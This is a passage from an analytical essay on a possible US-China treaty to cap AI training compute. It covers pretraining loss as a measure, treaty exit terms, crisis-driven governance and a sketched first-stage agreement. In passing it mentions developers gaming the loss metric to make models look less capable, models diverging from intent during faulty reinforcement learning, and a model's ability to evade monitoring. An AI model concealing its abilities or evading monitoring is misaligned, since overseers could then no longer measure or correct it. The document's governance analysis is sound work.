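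They suggest perplexity as a measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. Suppose a model gave the four words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 before reading each one. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, as if the model had been choosing each word from four equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss after the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

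OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure on 22 November and published his company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures. He also quotes a METR employee who prefers it to counting computation alone, because much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently.

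Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports the details in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*.

One drawback of limiting loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, even though it scores only 137 on the index and o3 scores 149.

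Developers can also game the measure. A company under a limit would want its model to look less capable than it is. Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss rises while the model stays as capable.

The remaining drawback, similar to the problem with the 1963 treaty, is that if governments limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan sees a greater risk at that stage that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

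Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his objections seem right. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is especially convincing.

Outsiders can estimate computation from chips and electricity, but computation is only loosely related to danger. Kaplan's other measures track danger more closely, but testers need access to the model and some way to tell whether the developer is hiding the model's abilities. It therefore seems best for negotiators to base the binding limit on computation and use the other measures to decide when to change that limit.

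Scientists from both countries should do this testing together. Joint tests could give both governments the same figures, as EMEP did for sulphur. But the tests still couldn't show exactly where the danger begins, so judging by the Magdeburg game, governments would probably keep arguing over the limit.

### Terms for leaving

The reversibility score depends partly on what happens when a country leaves. Finke examines the exit terms of eight international agreements or groups of agreements. None of them sets out conditions under which it ends because it has achieved its purpose. These five show how much the terms vary:

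| Agreement | First term | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936. |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left. |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002. |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Later treaties followed, but the last has expired. |
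| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 3 | The United States has left twice. |

Finke recommends a first term of five years for a cap on training. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

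The four-month notice period for withdrawal matches the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement got enough chips to catch up. Without such a country, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements.

Advance notice also reduces the advantage of the party that leaves. In the earlier breakout example, the United States needed two months and China six, because China had to gather chips first. If the United States left openly but without notice and China took a month to decide what to do, the American lead would be five months (1 + 6 − 2). With four months' notice, China could decide and gather most of the chips before the limit ended, which would shrink the lead to one month. This helps only when a government leaves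 openly, because one that cheats in secret gives no notice.

A first term of five years seems too long for a fixed cap. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after five years developers could do under the cap what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start (3^5). But if the term is short, companies that expect the agreement to end will spend its last months preparing for a race, as Finke also recognises. A term of about two years, with renewal talks starting well before the end, seems a reasonable compromise.

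### Does it take a crisis?

Few observers expected much from the September summit. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (*AI Safety*, 2026) expected little agreement on AI. Campbell (*The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, 2026) thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British think tank, doubt that better diplomacy could change this. Like Leicht, they see no reason for the United States to restrain its companies by treaty, and they add that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. They point out that the 2008 financial crisis led to new rules for banks and that the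 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international agreement on nuclear safety.

Chernobyl supports the argument only in part. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents. But they did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. Similarly, the AI incidents of 2026 have so far led to a channel for reporting accidents but no limits on what causes them.

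In the race model, a crisis matters if it raises governments' estimate of the danger. Raising that estimate from 5 to 20 percent would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and lower the scores for both incongruity and uncertainty. But governments might disagree about what caused the crisis, and a crisis big enough to persuade them could also be too big for anyone to recover from.

The Chatham House researchers want governments to prepare for a crisis by having treaty texts ready to use, agreeing on red lines, and giving safety institutes the authority to respond. In the cases they studied, governments responded best when they could use existing institutions and experts. Those preparations would be worthwhile even if an agreement is possible without a crisis. A deep limit on training may well require a crisis, but a modest first agreement might not.

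### A first-stage agreement

This sketch combines the rules that seem most useful. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and the numbers are only illustrations.

- **Start and term.** The agreement takes effect once the United States and China have both passed laws to enforce it, and lasts two years.
- **Limit.** Nobody in either country may use more than 5 × 10^26 operations to train one model, with pretraining and reinforcement learning counted together. After one year the limit falls by two thirds, unless both governments agree to keep it.
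- **Inspections.** Each country registers every site with more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, including foreign sites that its companies rent. Inspectors from the other country check how the chips are used but don't see model weights. Blocking an inspection counts as a violation.
- **Instalments.** Every three months, the United States licenses more computing power for registered Chinese sites, and China licenses more rare earth exports. Either can stop if the other breaks the agreement.
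- **Joint panel.** Scientists from both countries test the leading models on Kaplan's other three measures. Companies supply data, and the governments decide on the limits.
- **Narrow ban.** Companies may not release models that the panel finds can design dangerous pathogens.
- **Exit.** A party must give four months' notice and obey the limit until it leaves.

The limit falls by default because there are only two parties, and neither can outvote the other. If either could block every change, the limit would stay fixed while algorithms improved. A cut of two thirds exactly offsets a threefold improvement. It would lower the limit to about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, and a site with 10,000 H100s would need more than six months to exceed that.

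This would be a shallow agreement. By McCandlish's figures, even the lower limit would not affect most of this year's Claude models. The agreement wouldn't stop existing models from doing AI research either, and inspectors would probably have little access to military sites. Its main value would be the register, the inspectors and the shared test results, which a stricter agreement would need.

The sketched agreement doesn't change the scores for December 2026, but a second round of negotiators would start from its results. The table is a guess at what they would find if the first two years went well.

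| Dimension | Now | After the first stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff incongruity | 4 | 4 | The two countries are still rivals, and each still fears falling behind. |
| Cost asymmetry | 3 | 2 | The instalments have shown that computing power can compensate China. |
| Concentration of gains | 4 | 4 | The same few companies still take most of the gains. |
| Verifiability | 3 | 3 | Inspectors have more experience, but the parties still need them on site. |
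| Uncertainty | 4 | 3 | Joint tests have produced agreement on at least one of the three points. |
| Reversibility | 4 | 4 | Nobody can recall a released model or undo a permanent loss of control. |

The plain sum falls from 22 to 20, still three points above the sum for climate change. Malignancy times uncertainty falls further, from 28 to 18, but remains above climate change's 12.

If the joint panel succeeded and the instalments failed, the product would be 21, compared with 24 if the reverse happened. The panel would therefore help more, at least if multiplying is the right way to combine the scores. It is also the easiest part to begin, since the two governments could add joint testing to their existing dialogue before they agree on any limit.
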